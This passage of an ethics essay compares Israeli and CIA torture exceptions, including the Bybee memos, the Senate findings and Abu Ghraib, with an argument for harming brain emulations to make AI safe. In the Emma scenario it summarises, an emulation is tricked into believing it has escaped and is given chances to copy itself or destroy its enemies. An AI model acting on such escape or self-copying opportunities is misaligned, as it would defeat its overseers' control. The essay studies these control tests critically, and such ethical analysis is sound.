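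Israel's delegation rejected the claim of systematic abuse. Ambassador Daniel Meron said the country was the target of a disinformation campaign, and that individuals who broke the law were exceptions and had to answer for it. The army had ordered 13 criminal investigations into the mistreatment of detainees, and a military court had convicted one soldier. Kessing asked why the Committee should then disbelieve reports from five reliable institutions. Meron had said in his opening statement that the obligation to prevent torture applied to Israel's sovereign territory. Kessing also asked whether Israel still held that the Convention did not bind it in Gaza and the West Bank.

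The UN Committee against Torture's *Concluding observations on the 6th periodic report of Israel* (2025) followed at the end of the month. According to The Week's *Israel must investigate torture of detainees, UN Committee demands* (2025), the observations refer to a "de facto state policy of organised and widespread torture" and call for an independent commission to investigate. The Committee relied largely on reports from other bodies, so its observations are weaker evidence than a court's findings after a trial. But the reports came from many sources, and Israel had not held the kind of inquiry that could refute them.

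Much of this alleged abuse was not interrogational torture. Guards who starve or beat prisoners in a military camp are not trying to find out about a bomb, and Israel did not claim that necessity excused them. The war, anger over the massacre and overcrowded prisons could explain a great deal of the abuse, even without the exception that the Landau Commission accepted. That exception may still have contributed, because it left behind a complaints system that almost never led to a prosecution. Israel also had no specific crime of torture. The UN Committee had asked for one in 2016, and in 2020 the government reported that officials were still working on a draft.

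### Whether the exception saved lives

The government argues that it used the exception rarely and that the exception saved lives. In its report to the UN Committee, it describes the number of interrogations in which anyone raised the necessity defence as "scant" and a minute percentage of the total. The number and the methods are secret, and in 2009 a court rejected a request for similar details under the freedom of information law.

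The evidence that lives were saved comes mainly from individual cases. Between January 1996 and May 1998, terrorist attacks killed 121 people and injured 707. One petitioner in the 1999 case, Abd al-Rahman Ganimat, had taken part in the bombing of a Tel Aviv café that killed three women. After the Shin Bet interrogated his cell, it found an identical bomb in his village, and his interrogators said he had revealed other crucial information only because of the interrogation. Lawfare's *Back to the ‘Ticking Bomb’ Doctrine* describes the case of Assad Abu Ghosh, whose interrogation led to a bomb laboratory on the roof of his house. Suspects arrested as a result gave information about a second laboratory, and the police found an explosive vest hidden in Tel Aviv.

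Such discoveries very probably prevented some deaths, and opponents of torture should acknowledge that. The discoveries do not show that force was necessary, because nobody knows what the same men would have revealed under ordinary questioning. They also provide little evidence that force could stop a bomb due to explode within hours, since it took another two weeks to find the second laboratory. The government chose which successes to describe, while keeping secret how often interrogators used force and learned nothing.

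The 1999 judgment sharply restricted force from one day to the next, but what followed doesn't show whether force had prevented attacks. Attacks increased greatly from late 2000, when a second Palestinian uprising began, and the increase could have happened whatever methods the Shin Bet used.

### How far the exception became routine

By the definition given earlier, Israel had normalized the use of force in interrogations by the mid-1990s. Officials expected to need it, had written rules for it, and had assigned particular officers to approve it. Doctors were present at every interrogation site. Rabin's and B'Tselem's numbers are far too high for each case to have involved a known attack that only the suspect could help prevent. Israel did face a persistent danger, as a defender could point out, but that does not show that a given prisoner knew anything useful.

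The 1999 judgment reversed much of this, so normalization in Israel was not irreversible. Amit wrote in 2018 that the number of cases and the methods had changed since then, and the figure from 2002 supports him. The main cause was a public ruling on methods the government had admitted using. If the methods had stayed secret, there would have been no such ruling.

After 1999, interrogators used the exception less often, but it still had staff and procedures, and judges gradually relaxed the requirement of an imminent danger. It had no expiry date, so nobody had to persuade the Knesset to renew it. The Shin Bet records its necessity interrogations, and the inspector can read the files when someone complains. But without published totals, outsiders cannot tell whether interrogators used the exception less in quiet years, which would be the best sign that they still treated it as an exception.

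## The United States: the CIA programme and the spread of its methods

The American exception began in secret with one wounded prisoner, whereas Israel's government licensed force after a commission had published its reasons. Pakistani and American officers captured the prisoner, a Palestinian named Abu Zubaydah, in Pakistan on 28 March 2002. The CIA believed he was one of the highest-ranking members of al-Qaeda. The agency held him for 1,619 days, according to The Rendition Project, a British research group that traces the CIA's secret prisons.

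Six days after the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the CIA to capture and detain people who posed a serious threat, but he did not authorize coercive interrogation. The main source on what followed is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The committee found that the CIA did not review its past experience with coercion. The agency had once told Congress that inhumane techniques produce no intelligence and "will probably result in false answers".

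### Four months before the techniques

FBI agents who spoke Arabic questioned Abu Zubaydah first, and he told them he wanted to cooperate. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Interrogation of Abu Zubaydah* (2014) describes how they sat by his hospital bed and helped to nurse him. While a breathing tube kept him from speaking, he answered with an Arabic alphabet chart. On 10 April he told them that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed had planned the September 11 attacks.

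The CIA thought Abu Zubaydah was holding back a plan for the next attack. On 13 April one of its interrogators spent 11 minutes telling him that he had a "most important secret" and should signal when he was ready to discuss it. Abu Zubaydah apparently went to sleep. Two days later the CIA moved him to a white cell with halogen lights pointed into it, where guards played loud music or noise and usually kept him naked and short of sleep.

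He revealed no imminent attack but kept talking about al-Qaeda. On 20 April he told the FBI about two men who had brought him a plan for a radioactive bomb. One of them was Jose Padilla, an American whom the FBI arrested in May. The CIA later credited this information to techniques it did not start using until August. A defender of the programme could reply that the CIA was already depriving him of sleep in April, so the episode does not show that friendly questioning alone produced the information.

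### The two memoranda of August 2002

On 1 August 2002 Jay Bybee signed two memoranda as head of the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that tells the rest of the government what the law allows. In the first, *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A*, Bybee (2002) interpreted the 1994 statute against torture abroad. He concluded that physical pain is torture only if it is as intense as the pain of a serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death", and that mental suffering must last for months or even years.

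Bybee took the standard for physical pain from laws on health benefits. Those laws list severe pain among the symptoms that might make a sensible person expect serious damage without immediate treatment. They do not limit severe pain to cases of organ failure, and someone with a kidney stone can be in severe pain without being close to death.

Bybee also read the requirement of specific intent narrowly. On his reading, an official who knew that severe pain would follow would not be guilty if his objective was something else. An interrogator could always claim that his objective was information, although Bybee accepted that a jury would probably infer the intent to cause pain. He argued further that Congress could not limit how the president, as commander in chief, interrogated enemy fighters.

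If all this failed, an interrogator could plead necessity. Bybee made a ticking bomb argument that did not require certainty about the attack or what the detainee knew. Al-Qaeda had killed thousands of people, might have cells in the United States and wanted weapons of mass destruction, so a detainee "may possess information" that could prevent a worse attack. Any harm to him "would pale to insignificance" compared with such an attack. The defence would grow stronger as officials became more certain of what he knew, and as the expected attack became larger or more likely.

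Under the Convention against Torture, no emergency can justify torture. Bybee responded that Congress had not copied that clause into the statute. He also turned a defence for past acts into advice about future ones, which the Israeli Supreme Court had refused to do three years earlier. The similarity to the Israeli debate was not a coincidence, since CIA lawyers had cited Israel in a November 2001 draft memorandum as a possible basis for arguing that torture was necessary.

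The second memorandum, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), approved ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah. The mildest was grabbing him by the collar. Others included slapping him, pushing him into a wall, shutting him in a small box, keeping him awake for up to eleven days and waterboarding him. In waterboarding, interrogators tie a prisoner to a sloping bench and pour water over a cloth on his face so that he feels he is drowning. The lawyers relied on facts the CIA had supplied and warned that their advice might not apply if those facts changed.

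| What the CIA told the lawyers | What happened |
|---|---|
| The interrogators were certain that he was withholding information | They thought the aim was to become confident that he was not |
| They would not repeat the techniques very much | They used them in varying combinations, 24 hours a day, for 17 days in a row |
| They would escalate gradually towards the waterboard | They waterboarded him six and a half hours after they began |
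| They would push him against a flexible false wall | An interrogator later admitted that they had slammed him into a concrete one |
| They would make sure that his wound healed | Headquarters put the interrogation ahead of his medical care, and the wound got worse |

The CIA's evidence that the techniques were safe came from SERE, the American military's resistance training. The Air Force had trained 26,829 students between 1992 and 2001 and withdrawn only 0.14 per cent of them for psychological reasons. But before the interrogation began, the CIA officer in charge of the secret prison would not promise that the techniques would be as harmless to a man who believed he would be treated this way for the rest of his life.

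### Time in the Abu Zubaydah case

The CIA warned the Justice Department that "countless more Americans may die" unless Abu Zubaydah told what he knew. But it did not use the approved techniques until 4 August, 129 days after his capture. For the last 47 of those days, it kept him in isolation and nobody questioned him. His interrogators had left, partly to take time off.

Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, asked the CIA to wait for the attorney general's opinion and to find out whether waterboarding caused lasting mental harm. A government that wanted to obey the law was right to do both, but it would not have had time for either if a bomb had been due to explode that evening.

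Defenders of the programme can argue that the danger was real even if nobody could say when an attack would come. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, recalled in her foreword to its *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) how immediate the threat felt in late 2001, when somebody was mailing anthrax to newsrooms and senators. But a danger that lasts for months also leaves time for other methods.

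By 10 August the interrogators thought it "highly unlikely" that Abu Zubaydah had the information they wanted. Some staff were close to tears, and two or three were likely to ask for transfers if the interrogation went on. Headquarters still believed he was hiding something and ordered the interrogators to continue, which they did until 23 August. In one session he became unresponsive, with bubbles rising through his open mouth, and medical staff revived him.

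PBS's *The CIA Torture Report* says the CIA waterboarded Abu Zubaydah 83 times. That figure counts individual applications of water, not sessions. CIA cables describe two to four sessions a day with several applications in each, so 83 looks like a minimum. Recordings of a 21-hour period that included two sessions are missing.

The CIA's staff at the prison eventually concluded that Abu Zubaydah had been telling the truth. They still judged the interrogation a success, because they were now confident that he knew of no coming attack, and in a cable they recommended it as a "template for future interrogation of high value captives". By this standard, the techniques would count as a success whether or not a prisoner revealed a plot. Scheppele had warned that real interrogators would be tempted to use torture to learn whether there was a threat at all, as the CIA did with Abu Zubaydah, its first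 prisoner.

### Psychologists and doctors

James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, the two contract psychologists who had devised the techniques, probably wrote the cable. They had worked in the Air Force's SERE programme, and neither had interrogated a real prisoner. They based their method on "learned helplessness", the passivity of someone who has found that nothing he does makes a difference.

The psychologists interrogated prisoners and also assessed whether the same prisoners were fit for further interrogation. *Details re 05 August 02 Cycle of Interrogations of Abu Zubaydah* (2002), a CIA cable about the second day, uses the term "interrogators" for the SERE psychologists. They later helped to evaluate the programme. In 2005 they formed a company to carry out their work for the CIA, which paid it $81 million before ending the contract in 2009. By 2008 contractors made up 85 per cent of the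 staff of the CIA's interrogation group.

Shue and Wolfendale argue that a government needs trained torturers before an emergency begins. The CIA began without them and started its training course more than three months after it first used the techniques, so a government can evidently improvise. But within three years, this improvisation had led to a company with a financial interest in continuing the programme.

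Doctors and other medical staff also made the programme possible. The Office of Legal Counsel had approved the techniques on the understanding that a medical expert would be present and would stop them if necessary. Medical staff raised objections, but managers regularly overruled them. Medical staff also treated at least one prisoner's swelling so that interrogators could continue to keep him standing and awake.

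In *Experiments in Torture* (2010), the American organization Physicians for Human Rights made the more serious accusation that the monitoring amounted to illegal research on prisoners. CIA medical guidelines had told staff to record how much water interrogators used in each waterboarding, how long it lasted and how the prisoner looked afterwards, to inform later medical judgements. Staff had also recommended salt solution in place of plain water and compared how prisoners reacted to different combinations of techniques. The organization argued that the CIA used what it learned from some prisoners to refine what it did to others, and to give its lawyers evidence that the methods were safe.

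The CIA denied that it had conducted research on any detainee. Whether it did depends partly on the definition of research, which under American rules is a systematic investigation designed to produce general knowledge. Watching a prisoner's breathing to keep him alive is not research, but keeping records to improve the procedure for the next prisoner is much closer to it. Nobody, however, has published a study protocol or shown that the CIA set out to run an experiment. Two senior CIA officers who reviewed the programme thought they could not assess how well the techniques worked without breaking the federal rules on human experimentation. The agency therefore recognized that a proper test would be unethical, but it kept using the untested techniques.

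### What the Senate committee found

The committee's staff spent almost four years reading more than six million pages of CIA cables, emails and reports. They did not interview CIA officials, because a criminal investigation was under way and the agency would not compel its employees to appear, but they had transcripts of earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general. The full study is more than 6,700 pages long and remains classified. The committee published a summary in December 2014.

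The CIA had claimed that it held fewer than 100 people and used the techniques on less than a third of them. The committee found that the CIA held at least 119 people, used the techniques on at least 39, and held at least 26 who did not meet its own standard for detention. At one prison, which the committee calls COBALT, the CIA kept almost no detailed records in 2002, and untrained officers used harsh methods that no one had approved. A prisoner there died in November 2002, probably of hypothermia, after officers left him half naked and chained to a concrete floor.

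The CIA held two of the 26 only because a prisoner had invented information about them after interrogators used the techniques on him. It held another, a man with an intellectual disability, to put pressure on a relative. The agency also used the techniques on at least 17 people without authorization from headquarters, and rarely disciplined anyone for it. The lawyers had written the exception for one supposedly senior terrorist, but the CIA applied it to people who met none of its conditions.

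The committee found that seven of the 39 prisoners produced no intelligence. It examined 20 successes that the CIA had most often credited to the techniques, and rejected the CIA's claim in every case. In some, the prisoner's information had nothing to do with the success. In the others, the CIA already had the information from another source, or the prisoner had given it before the techniques began. Abu Zubaydah's interrogations led to 766 intelligence reports by September 2006, but he provided much the same amount and kind of information before, during and after August 2002.

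The CIA (2013) had already replied in a memorandum that it released with the study. It admitted that it had never carried out an independent analysis of whether the techniques worked, and that the psychologists had a conflict of interest. Zenko, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the first admission should disturb people as much as anything in the study. John Brennan, the CIA's director, also accepted that the agency had been unprepared to run secret prisons. But according to Good Morning America, he maintained that the techniques had produced valuable intelligence and denied that the CIA had misrepresented their results.

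Six of the committee's seven Republicans dissented. In *Minority Views of Vice Chairman Chambliss*, Chambliss, Burr and colleagues wrote that they had "no doubt" that the detention programme saved lives (quoted by KEYT, a Californian television station). They also agreed with Brennan's earlier remark that the study was a "prosecutor's brief" (quoted in MPR News, *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program*, 2014).

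The lack of interviews is a weakness, since officials might have explained what they meant in a hurried cable. It matters less for the central dispute, because cables written at the time are good evidence of whether a prisoner gave a name before or after interrogators first used the techniques. The Republicans' claim is about the whole detention programme, which included many prisoners who talked without the techniques, so it could be true even if the techniques added nothing. Neither side can show what the 39 would have said under ordinary questioning.

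### From the CIA to Abu Ghraib

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) traced similar methods through the military and found that they had not come only from the CIA. In December 2001, before the CIA had captured Abu Zubaydah, the Pentagon's lawyers asked the agency that oversees SERE training for help with prisoners. In September 2002, SERE instructors trained interrogators from the Guantánamo prison camp. A CIA lawyer visited the camp the following month and discussed with its staff what the law allowed.

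Guantánamo's commander then asked for harsher methods. On 2 December 2002 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, approved stress positions, isolation, hooding, forced nudity and the use of dogs to frighten prisoners. He withdrew the general permission six weeks later, after the Navy's chief lawyer objected. By then interrogators had used many of these methods on Mohammed al-Qahtani, whom the government suspected of being an intended September 11 hijacker. He had been in American custody for about a year, far longer than the hours assumed in a ticking bomb case. In 2009 the Pentagon official responsible for the military trials said that his treatment was torture and that she had refused to prosecute him because of it.

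The methods spread even after Rumsfeld withdrew his approval. A special operations unit in Afghanistan had obtained a copy of the approval and used it in writing its own rules. A sister unit took those rules to Iraq in 2003, and an officer at the Abu Ghraib prison adapted them for the interrogators there. In September 2003 the American commander in Iraq approved the use of stress positions and dogs in interrogations throughout the country.

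The legal reasoning also spread to the military. In March 2003 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sent the Pentagon a memorandum, *Military Interrogation of Alien Unlawful Combatants Held Outside the United States* (2003), which offered military interrogators the same defence of necessity. The memorandum extended an argument about a supposed leader of al-Qaeda to unlawful combatants in general.

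The Armed Services Committee concluded that the abuse at Abu Ghraib was not just the work of a few soldiers acting on their own. The documents support that conclusion for the nudity, dogs and stress positions. They show that methods remained in use after permission for them was withdrawn, and spread to a war the permission was not written for. They do not explain everything in the photographs, since nobody had approved piling naked prisoners in a pyramid, and some of the guards seem to have hurt prisoners for amusement. They also do not show that every method came from the CIA, because the agency and the military had both borrowed from SERE.

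### How the programme ended

Bybee's first memorandum leaked in June 2004, and the Justice Department withdrew it. The programme continued because the department approved the techniques again in new opinions in 2005, relying partly on the CIA's inaccurate claims about lives saved.

When the Supreme Court agreed in *Rasul v. Bush* to consider whether Guantánamo prisoners could challenge their detention, the CIA moved its prisoners off the base. In December 2005 Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of any prisoner in American custody. Six months later, in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, the Supreme Court held that the basic protections of the Geneva Conventions covered the conflict with al-Qaeda. The CIA suspended the techniques after these decisions, as it had briefly in 2004, and then resumed them.

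According to the Intelligence Committee, press reports, legal worries and other countries' reluctance to host the prisons gradually weakened the programme. The CIA had taken in at least 113 prisoners by the end of 2004, and took only six more after that. It last used the techniques on 8 November 2007, according to the committee, or that December, according to *Statement from Director Brennan on the SSCI Study* (Brennan, 2014).

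Congress voted in February 2008 to restrict the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army Field Manual, which rules out physical force, but Bush vetoed the bill. President Barack Obama imposed the same restriction by executive order in January 2009. Feinstein warned that a later president could overturn the order "with the stroke of a pen". In November 2015 Congress therefore made the manual's limits law for the interrogation of anyone held in an armed conflict, and required the government to give the Red Cross prompt access to these prisoners. Donald Trump promised during his 2016 campaign to bring back waterboarding, but his first administration did not.

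The CIA had normalized its techniques by any reasonable measure, since it had a template, a contractor and a staff, and used the techniques without good evidence that a prisoner knew of an attack. That it still gave them up, together with the fall in Israeli cases after 1999, is strong evidence that normalization can be reversed. The Shin Bet stopped because of a public judgment, and the CIA stopped because outsiders found out what it was doing and made it difficult to continue. Neither agency had itself decided that the danger had passed. The CIA's use of the techniques may also have fallen partly because many al-Qaeda leaders were dead or captured by 2005.

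### The confessions at Guantánamo

The government prosecuted nobody for designing or running the programme. A criminal inquiry into the deaths of two prisoners ended without charges in 2012. Two surviving prisoners and relatives of the man who died at COBALT sued Mitchell and Jessen, who settled the case in 2017.

The government has found it very hard to try the men it tortured. The CIA waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed 183 times in 2003. In January 2007 the government sent FBI agents to Guantánamo to question him and others again, hoping for confessions a court would accept. In April 2025 a military judge excluded the confession of one of his co-defendants, Ammar al-Baluchi. On 28 August 2026 Lieutenant Colonel Michael Schrama, also a military judge, excluded Mohammed's confession.

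The judge, Schrama, found that the prosecution had not proved that Mohammed spoke voluntarily. The FBI had interviewed him in a former CIA prison four months after he arrived, and Schrama wrote that the sessions "did not represent a genuine break from his past treatment" (Lawdragon, *Judge Cites Extraordinary Abuse in Suppressing Alleged 9/11 Mastermind's Confession*, 2026). Nobody had given Mohammed the usual warning about his right to silence. But Frank Pellegrino, one of the agents, told CBS News that he could not have made it clearer to Mohammed that he did not have to talk (*Judge throws out confession by alleged 9/11 mastermind Khalid Sheikh Mohammed*, 2026).

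Schrama excluded Mustafa al-Hawsawi's statements on 2 October and Walid bin Attash's on 7 October, which left the prosecution without a confession from any of the four remaining defendants. Lawdragon's *Sept. 11 Judge Suppresses Final FBI Confession* (2026) reports that prosecutors have lost five confessions, counting a separate case over the bombing of an American warship, and that no ruling has favoured the government. Prosecutors can appeal, and they still have documents and intercepted telephone calls, although the defence is contesting some of that evidence too.

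The ticking bomb argument leaves out what happens when the government later wants to try the captive. Three of the defendants, including Mohammed, agreed in 2024 to plead guilty to avoid the death penalty, but the defence secretary withdrew from the agreements and an appeals court upheld his decision in 2025. Schrama has set the trial for June 2028, almost 27 years after the attacks. According to the Free Press Journal's *9/11 Case Suffers Major Blow* (2026), the United States maintains that it may hold Mohammed indefinitely even if no court convicts him.

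## The argument from AI catastrophe for harming emulated subjects

Emulated human subjects do not exist yet, so the records of Israel and the United States apply to them only by analogy. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that complete maps of the connections between neurons exist only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show single synapses, the junctions between neurons, measures about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Work on flies has gone much further. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a network of 172,433 simulated neurons from a map of one fly's brain and nerve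 cord and connected it to a simulated body. Without training, the simulated fly found its way around obstacles to 95 per cent of the odour sources, compared with 18 per cent when the researchers scrambled the wiring. The model lacked the electrical connections between neurons and the background activity of a living brain. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. But they derived the wiring from magnetic resonance scans, which cannot show individual synapses, so they did not copy any particular person's brain.

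### The argument reconstructed

An AI system is aligned if its goals fit human values. Some researchers fear that a powerful unaligned system could kill everyone or take control of the future away from humanity. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that emulation will lead to AI systems built like human minds, which might be easier to align. People know much more about what humans want and how they go wrong than about unfamiliar artificial minds. Emulated scientists might also speed up safety research, because a computer could run many copies of them faster than a brain works.

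The first human emulations would probably have serious faults. Recordings of brain activity often do not determine all the settings that a model needs, so researchers would have to find the rest by trial and error. An emulation with the wrong settings might resemble a person with severe brain damage. It might be terrified or in pain and unable to say so.

These hopes and worries combine into an argument with five premises:

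1. Unaligned AI may kill or disempower everyone.
2. Emulations would lower that risk, either as a safer kind of AI or by speeding up safety research.
3. Nobody can develop useful emulations without trials that gravely harm some of them.
4. Nothing less harmful would lower the risk as much in the time available.
5. Lowering the risk outweighs the wrong of harming the emulated subjects.

If all five premises are true, it is permissible for a laboratory to harm emulated subjects. This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Zanichelli and colleagues supply some of its parts, but they leave ethics out of their report and do not draw this conclusion.

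The argument should be taken seriously because many people accept similar reasoning about animals. Laboratories hurt mice and monkeys to develop medicines for diseases that threaten far fewer people than human extinction would. An emulation researcher might also have better motives than an interrogator who needs his captive to suffer, since the researcher would usually prefer his subjects to feel no pain.

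### What happens to Emma

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine what such trials could involve. In their story, AI systems cause a series of disasters in the 2030s, and governments ban any system more advanced than the best of 2030. By 2080, a company called OpenMind has turned to whole-brain emulation, which the ban does not cover. It scans the brains of thousands of eager volunteers and combines them into a single emulation, Emma.

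At first Emma is incoherent. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis, and after another million or so she can think clearly. OpenMind then tests what she would do if her interests conflicted with humanity's. It tricks her into believing she has escaped, and gives her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she makes the wrong choice, the engineers erase her memory, adjust her settings and test her again. They make her feel stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has an unwelcome thought, until she stops having it. They also put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether she keeps her values.

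This stage lasts about 10 million subjective years (years as Emma experiences them) but just under two calendar years. OpenMind then makes many copies of her and tests how they behave in groups, for about another 10 billion subjective years. At 80 years per lifetime, the two stages equal 125,000 and 125 million human lifetimes.

Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind wrongs Emma in ten ways. It creates her for its own purposes, although it can foresee the harm, and destroys many versions of her in the process. It makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her and keeps her under constant surveillance. It exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. They add that a mind so unlike ours might be vulnerable to harms we cannot imagine, so a laboratory that dealt with all ten wrongs would still have to show that it had not missed any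 others.

Of the wrongs done to Emma, only her suffering closely resembles torture. Much of the rest comes from trying to make her safe. To find out how she would behave if she were free, OpenMind has to deceive her into believing that she is. Removing her pain would therefore leave most of the wrongs in place. It might also be impossible, since her brain spends millions of years in states that no human brain has been in, and nobody could be sure which of them hurt. Disabling her capacity for pain altogether would probably impair the rest of her mind.

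Some of the ten may be easier to justify than Bradley and Saad allow. They say confining Emma wrongs her because she is innocent, but governments quarantine innocent people with dangerous infections, and most of us think this can be right. The comparison only partly supports OpenMind's case, because health officials do not infect people to study them.

Emma's case is also as imaginary as the ticking bomb, and we should treat its details with the same caution. Bradley and Saad chose the number of years and the composite brain, and they say they are not predicting how a typical emulation will fare. A more careful laboratory might copy one volunteer and run the emulation for a month. The scale would be far smaller, but the laboratory would still have to choose between deceiving its subject and giving up its best test of safety.

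### Whether anyone would suffer

An emulation might feel nothing, in which case there would be no victim. People have already argued about whether virtual flies feel anything. When a new map of a fly's nervous system came out in 2026, enthusiasts connected it to video games, and someone on Reddit suggested that they were torturing a virtual fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that "we have not uploaded flies" and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He pointed out that the map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or the electrical properties of each cell.

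Mineault is probably right about these flies, but his reasons will apply less and less as models improve. The moral status of virtual animals is uncertain, so Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat them. Under this principle, researchers who would not do something to a real mouse would need a reason to do it to an emulated one.

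An emulation's behaviour will not settle whether it suffers. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained a separate artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked much like a fly, although a fly's brain played no part in it. An emulation could similarly cry out without suffering, or suffer without showing it. Bradley and Saad note that a company has more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than suffering itself.

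The same experiment weakens the second premise. People who expect emulations to be safe expect them to have human values for the same reasons humans do. A model that merely behaves like a kind person in tests might behave differently in a situation that nobody tested. Researchers can therefore trust an emulation's values only if they have accurately copied the causes of human behaviour. But the more accurately they copy those causes, the more likely the emulation is to be able to suffer.

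Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50 per cent or more. They think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that her interests matter about as much as an ordinary human's below 1 per cent. In a 2020 survey they cite, about 22 per cent of philosophers of mind rejected or leaned towards rejecting the idea that future AI systems could be conscious, while about 50 per cent accepted or leaned towards accepting it. But even at 1 per cent, the 10 billion years of group testing would amount to an expected 100 million years of experience that matters about as much as a human's. Someone who wants to act on a small chance of AI catastrophe cannot consistently ignore a small chance of harm on this scale.

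### The lesser evil and the less scrupulous rival

OpenMind could give Emma enough pleasure to outweigh the pain, and argue that her life is good on balance and that she would never have existed without the testing. Bradley and Saad borrow a reply from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that supporting a colleague's pay rise does not entitle you to punch her in the nose. Pleasure given to a later copy also cannot make up for what OpenMind did to the earlier copies it deleted.

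OpenMind's better defence is that treating Emma well would lead to something worse. Bradley and Saad consider three versions of this defence. A less ethical company might capture the market first and treat its emulations even worse. Unsafe emulations might disempower humanity. Or the harm to civilization from the delay might outweigh the harm to Emma. The second version appeals to the danger from emulations themselves, whereas the reconstructed argument appeals to the danger from AI in general. OpenMind is in a weak position to appeal to either, because it creates the first danger by building emulations, and the ban on advanced AI has already limited the second without Emma's help.

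Bradley and Saad answer that history is full of atrocities in which people harmed outsiders to benefit their own group. We normally set a very high bar for harming some individuals in the hope of helping others, so they think our first response to OpenMind should be scepticism. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but it does not show that no evidence could be strong enough. They accept this, and say they are not claiming that aligning such systems is unjustifiable in principle.

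They call the appeal to a less scrupulous rival perversely self-fulfilling. If every company mistreats its emulations because it expects the others to, the companies create the race that each fears. If every company ignored this reasoning, the race would slow and the excuse would lose its force. They add that OpenMind, as the leading company, has a special duty not to make the race worse.

A company could accept all this and still say that it cannot control its rivals. If a competitor will mistreat its emulations whatever OpenMind does, OpenMind's restraint will not help those emulations. Dershowitz's case for torture warrants started from a similar premise, that governments would torture anyway. Bradley and Saad admit that the fact that the reasoning is self-fulfilling may not be a decisive objection, because the ethics of technological races is difficult.

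The appeal to a rival also assumes that winning the race would stop the rival, but companies that lose a race to a new product usually go on to sell their own version of it. Suppose a rival would mistreat a million emulated subjects if it came first, and OpenMind would mistreat 400,000. If OpenMind wins and the rival gives up, 600,000 subjects are spared. If the rival carries on and mistreats 700,000, the total rises to 1.1 million.

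### How the case compares with a ticking bomb

The table compares the usual ticking bomb case with the argument for harming emulated subjects.

| | Ticking bomb case | Argument from AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Specific threat | One bomb in one city | Many possible disasters, whose likelihood experts dispute |
| Responsibility of the victim | The captive planted the bomb | The subject has done nothing, and the people citing the danger created it |
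| Possession of the key | The captive knows where the bomb is | Nobody knows the answer, and the trials may not reveal it |
| Time left | Hours | Probably years, but nobody can yet build a human emulation |
| Alternatives | None, because the story rules them out | Slower AI development, other safety research and work on simpler animals |
| One-off act | The police torture one man once | Researchers run many trials on many copies |

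The victim's innocence matters most to someone who, like McMahan, justifies torture on the grounds that the captive is responsible for the threat. Emma is not responsible for the threat, so she is not liable to be harmed. The laboratory can argue only that harming her is the lesser evil, and the same reasoning might require the police to torture a terrorist's small child.

The terrorist can also end his ordeal by telling the truth, if he knows it, but Emma has no secret to give up. Most experiments fail or give unclear results, so a laboratory would harm many subjects for each useful discovery, and it could not know beforehand which trials would produce one. In this respect its trials resemble the CIA's interrogation of Abu Zubaydah, which went on for weeks in search of a plot he knew nothing about.

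The laboratory's case for harming emulated subjects is stronger than the case for torture in two ways. The bomb in Shue's example threatens Paris, while unaligned AI might kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. A person might also agree to let a laboratory scan and emulate his brain, whereas nobody volunteers to be tortured for information.

### Consent before the scan

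In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose choosing the first person to emulate from volunteers who have given informed consent. They would exclude research staff and their families, who might feel under pressure. Candidates would train for a long time, as astronauts do, which would give them time to think and to withdraw. Feygin and colleagues also argue that the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's rules for medical research on human beings, would cover this work, and would arguably cover later research on the emulation, which would be identifiable human data.

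Volunteers regularly accept pain and risk in medical research, and we admire them for it. If an emulation remembered agreeing to a painful trial, still agreed, and could stop whenever it liked, much of the comparison with torture would fail. This is the best argument for allowing some harmful trials, and it does not depend on the threat of catastrophe.

The conditions would be hard to meet. Feygin and colleagues concede that nobody could give a volunteer a full list of the risks. They also worry that a volunteer might regret the decision and be unable to undo it, perhaps because ethical rules by then forbid switching the emulation off. They compare this to the Human Genome Project, whose donors could not remove their genetic information from its public database.

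It is also unclear whose consent counts. If the emulation is a continuation of the volunteer, it may inherit his promise. If it is a new person, the volunteer has agreed to someone else's pain, much as a parent might sign a child up for a harmful experiment. Emma's position is worse because she is a composite of thousands of people and is not simply a continuation of any of them.

Resetting an emulation makes its consent especially unreliable. Suppose a volunteer agrees to a year of painful trials, and his emulation asks to stop after a month. In ordinary medical research, a participant could leave at any time. But the laboratory could delete the emulation and start again from the original scan. The new copy would remember agreeing to the trials but not asking to stop. By repeating this every month, the laboratory could get a year of trials from copies that each consented at first and later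 asked to stop.

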